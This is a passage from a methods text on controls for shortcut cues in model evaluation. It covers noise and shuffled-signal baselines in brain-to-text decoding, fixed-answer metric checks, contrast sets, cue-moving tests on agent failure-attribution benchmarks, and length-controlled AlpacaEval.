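Replacing the signal with noise tests everything except the signal at once, so researchers don't have to isolate the cue first. Jo and colleagues, who ran all four combinations of EEG and noise, used recordings in which an eye tracker shows which word a person is reading. This let them give a model 840 EEG measurements for each word. Their noise had the same length as the EEG and therefore kept the number of words. They also used a stimulus-identity split. These are the BLEU-1 scores for two pretrained text models, with and without the true preceding words:

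| Trained on | Tested on | BART | BART, true words given | T5 | T5, true words given |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 | 16.6 | 43.5 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 | 15.4 | 43.5 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 | 16.0 | 43.5 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 43.6 |

In the third row, the system could not have learned from EEG, so a higher score than in the bottom row would suggest an accidental difference between the inputs. T5 scores about one point higher when trained and tested on EEG than when trained and tested on noise, but the difference shrinks to half a point on another selection of the reading data. Jo and colleagues report one score for each condition, so the difference could be random variation.

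The outputs show why EEG made so little difference. For a review that calls a film "not particularly good", BART with EEG wrote, "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Many other outputs also began with "He was". When BART received the true preceding words, it produced text about a good or bad movie, but the output was identical for EEG and noise, so any sign of the review's content came from those words. *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) is the journal version of this study.

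*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* extended the comparison to eight models on the same kind of data and again found no reliable difference between EEG and noise. It also introduced a new benchmark, COFETT, in which people silently recall sentences many times. The paper reports that models do much better on COFETT with EEG than with noise. For BrainBART, the correlation between the predicted and true text embeddings is 14.9% with EEG and 5.96% with noise. But BrainBART's noise score is also exactly 5.96% on the older data, and the other seven models' noise scores are likewise identical on the two datasets. These are probably not separate measurements, so the comparison may lack a valid baseline, which would require noise with the same timing and lengths as the recordings it replaces.

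### Why noise can miss a cue

NeuSpeech's collapse on noise didn't rule out a length cue, because the model had never trained on noise. A network could estimate a sentence's duration by counting the samples whose strength is typical of MEG. Even if it used only duration, Gaussian noise with a different typical strength would make its count wrong, and its score would collapse. A network retrained on the noise could learn to count those samples instead, but its score would show only how well a network can do with the length cue, not whether the original network used it, so it is best to run both tests.

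A noise test can also miss a cue if the noise destroys it. Jayalath and Parker Jones's synthetic signal matched the MEG score only when neighbouring windows shared samples. Someone who had tested only separate noise windows would have concluded that the decoder's score came largely from the brain. The noise therefore needs to preserve the suspected cue. Testing for a duration cue requires noise with the original lengths, and testing for an overlap cue requires one continuous signal for the whole sentence.

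### Shuffled signals

Unlike generated noise, shuffled real recordings keep the typical properties of brain activity, but the way researchers shuffle them determines which cues survive. If they swap whole recordings between sentences, each recording keeps its original length, so neither its length nor its brain response matches the new sentence. A low score then can't show which of the two matches the model needed.

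*Brain-to-text*, a study that decoded speech from electrodes on the surface of the brain, trained its comparison model on shifted data instead. The researchers moved the training signal by half its length and left the labels in place. The labels kept their frequencies and timing, but each was paired with brain activity from another moment. A cue in the timing of the labels would survive this shift but not a swap of whole recordings.

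*Feasibility of decoding covert speech in ECoG with a Transformer* compares its decoder with one trained on signals shuffled in time. Shuffling the samples within a recording preserves its length and each sensor's average level, but destroys the order. If the decoder trained on shuffled signals did well, the reason could be either length or real differences in average brain activity. Replacing the signals with noise of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

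### Scoring the same answer every time

A model that ignores its input can still get a respectable score if the metric is generous. The simplest check is to submit one fixed answer for every example. Xinyu Zhang and colleagues did this with BERTScore, the similarity measure based on a language model:

| Fixed output | BERTScore | Word error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| "the the" | 0.868 | 0.953 |
| "the" | 0.826 | 0.965 |
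| "In the eye the" | 0.814 | 0.964 |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 | 0.997 |

The fixed answer "the the" gets a higher BERTScore than the roughly 0.84 quoted for text decoded from MEG. BERTScore depends on the texts and settings, so comparisons across papers are risky, and researchers should calculate their own fixed-answer score.

An empty output is a natural reference point for word error rate because it always scores 100%, with one error for every true word. In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, BART with EEG input did worse than that, scoring 108% when it was not given the true preceding words.

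Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give an example where the choice of metric changes how a shortcut compares with a real model. In the Aegis benchmark, a model must name every AI agent that contributed to a failure. Always blaming every agent scores 49.2% on micro-F1, which gives credit for partly correct lists, while GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. If only an exactly correct list counts, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

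A fixed answer also helps interpret a noise control. If a model given noise scores about the same as the best fixed answer, it is probably just producing common text. If it scores much higher, something in the form of the input, such as its length, must be helping. But a fixed answer tests only the metric, so it can't reveal a cue that varies from one example to the next.

### Fixing, matching or adjusting for a cue

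Once researchers have identified a cue, they can remove it in three ways:

| Method | What changes | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the cue | All inputs get the same value, such as three seconds | The signal must survive the change | Lost evidence can look like a lost shortcut |
| Match on the cue | Wrong candidates get the same value as the right one | Enough similar candidates must exist | Unusual examples drop out of the test |
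| Adjust for the cue | Only the final scores change | A formula must describe the cue's effect | The formula removes too little or too much |

Fixing a cue at the same value for every input is the most thorough control if the cue is easy to measure, but it can also remove useful information, as when trimming silence from voice recordings removed useful sounds. Matching each query's candidates on the cue leaves the inputs intact. If all candidates for a query last 2.4 seconds, a ranker that uses only length performs at chance, even if the candidates for other queries have different lengths. But a sentence with a unique length has no matching candidates, and matched candidates may still differ in another cue.

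For multiple-choice questions, Chandak and colleagues remove the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the reference answer. On difficult mathematics questions, they measured how well each method agreed with a rule-based check of the written answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A small matching model scored 0.97, while ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. Shortcuts explain only part of that gap, because options also allow lucky guesses and let a model check each option against the problem. Removing the options works only for questions specific enough to have one answer.

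Sometimes the experiment's design creates the cue. Auditory attention decoding uses EEG to identify which of several voices a person is listening to. If long blocks of a recording share the same answer, slow changes in the EEG can reveal the block, and therefore the answer. In *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected new recordings without blocks. The accuracy of deep networks fell sharply, while a linear model that reconstructs the sound largely kept its accuracy. However, brain activity also followed the speech more closely in the block recordings, so some of the drop may come from a weaker signal in the new ones.

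### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Statistical adjustment is useful when neither the inputs nor the outputs can be held to a fixed length. AlpacaEval scores a chatbot by the share of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges its answer better than a baseline model's. GPT-4 Turbo tends to rate longer answers higher, so a chatbot can raise its score by writing more.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the score would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a formula for the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

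$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, represents the general difference in quality, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. In the middle term, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

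If the quality term is −0.4, the length term 0.8 and the difficulty term zero, the formula gives a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term it gives 40%, so the answer is likely to win only because it is longer.

To test the adjustment, the researchers asked chatbots to be concise or detailed. These are the win rates:

| Model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, detailed |
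|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The difference between the two prompts shrinks from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the baseline model. For Claude 2.1 it shrinks only from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows slightly, though it becomes smaller relative to the win rate. Some of the remaining difference may reflect real quality, since a concise answer can omit something useful. The adjustment may also remove credit that a longer answer deserves, because the formula doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding.

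Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for an improvement is modest (p = 0.07), and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena's voters may have biases of their own.

Adjusting for length can also create a new way to cheat. A developer could cut an answer short whenever the chatbot is doing badly. The formula would then attribute those losses to shortness, and setting the length term to zero would remove them. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk with a small penalty on large length effects, so the formula attributes poor results to the model first.

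### Contrast sets

A contrast set consists of existing examples with small edits, many of which change the right answer. A model that relies on a word should fail when an edit reverses the label but leaves that word in place. Gardner and colleagues made such sets for several datasets in 2020, and *Competency Problems* analyses when the edits remove cues.

Suppose 90% of the reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, and the editors change other words. If every edit reverses the label, 90% of the edited reviews with "amazing" will be negative. The cue is as strong as before but points the other way. In general, if a share $p$ of the original examples with a word have a certain label, and edits reverse the label with probability $s$, the share after editing is

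$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

When $s$ is one half, $p'$ is one half for any value of $p$, so Gardner and colleagues recommend edits that reverse the label about half of the time. In the edited questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, the typical word had a reversal rate of 43%, and almost no word remained suspicious. In the film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews contained about as many word cues as the originals.

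The same film-review edits can still be a good test if a model earns credit only when it gets both the original and the edited version right. A model that relies on the word "amazing" will then fail every pair that keeps the word, much as a text-only model fails Winoground's paired captions. The test's weakness is that editors may develop habits, such as adding "not" to reverse a label. Gardner and colleagues also had to assume that edits to different words are independent, which they consider unrealistic, and they present the half-and-half rule as a guideline.

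### Moving a cue to the wrong answer

When a cue has a position, researchers can move it without changing the evidence. Xu and Gao did this with runs by ALFAgent, an AI agent that plays text games. The benchmark's makers had inserted one error into each run, and the agent's written reasoning stops right after it. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore locates the error in 310 of 311 runs.

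Researchers compared general models with models fine-tuned on runs in which the last step with reasoning was always the faulty one. The fine-tuned models scored at least 99.7% at locating the faulty step, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, a general model. The researchers then filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, so that the last step with reasoning was no longer the faulty one. The fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the general models lost at most 9. A simple classifier that reads each step separately, and so can't tell where the reasoning stops, also lost 9 points. The added text alone can therefore explain a loss of about 9 points, but not one of 31 or more.

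At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, and most wrong answers fell elsewhere after the error. If Xu and Gao had counted only the answers that followed the cue, they would have concluded that these models hardly used it, but the loss of accuracy shows that the models depended on it.

ALFAgent's runs also contain a cue in their wording. The classifier that reads one step at a time found the faulty step in all 311 runs. After the researchers had another model rephrase the faulty step, the classifier still found it in 273 of 285 runs, so most of the cue remained. GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed after the rephrasing, but this doesn't show that it ignored the wording. Before interpreting a result like this, researchers need to rerun the cue-only baseline to check that the cue is gone.

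### Scoring only where the cue fails

It takes less work to leave the examples unchanged and score a model only on those that the cue-only baseline gets wrong. On AFTraj, another failure-attribution benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that receives only the words of the current step. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, but both were right on only 36. GPT-4.1 scored 56.8% on the 81 failures that the classifier missed, so it must have used something other than the cue the classifier relied on.

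The classifier and GPT-4.1 had equal totals only because of the mix of examples. The classifier scored 65.7% to GPT-4.1's 48.1% on errors that the benchmark's makers had inserted, but only 20.0% to GPT-4.1's 54.5% on errors that agents had made naturally. GPT-4.1 would have beaten the classifier on a benchmark with a larger share of natural errors.

The remaining examples may contain other cues, like the nouns that helped BERT with the harder part of SNLI, and they may be unusual or mislabelled. They may also be too few. For example, the rule based on where the reasoning stops fails in only one of the 311 ALFAgent runs, so the only way to find out whether a model depends on that rule is to move the cue.
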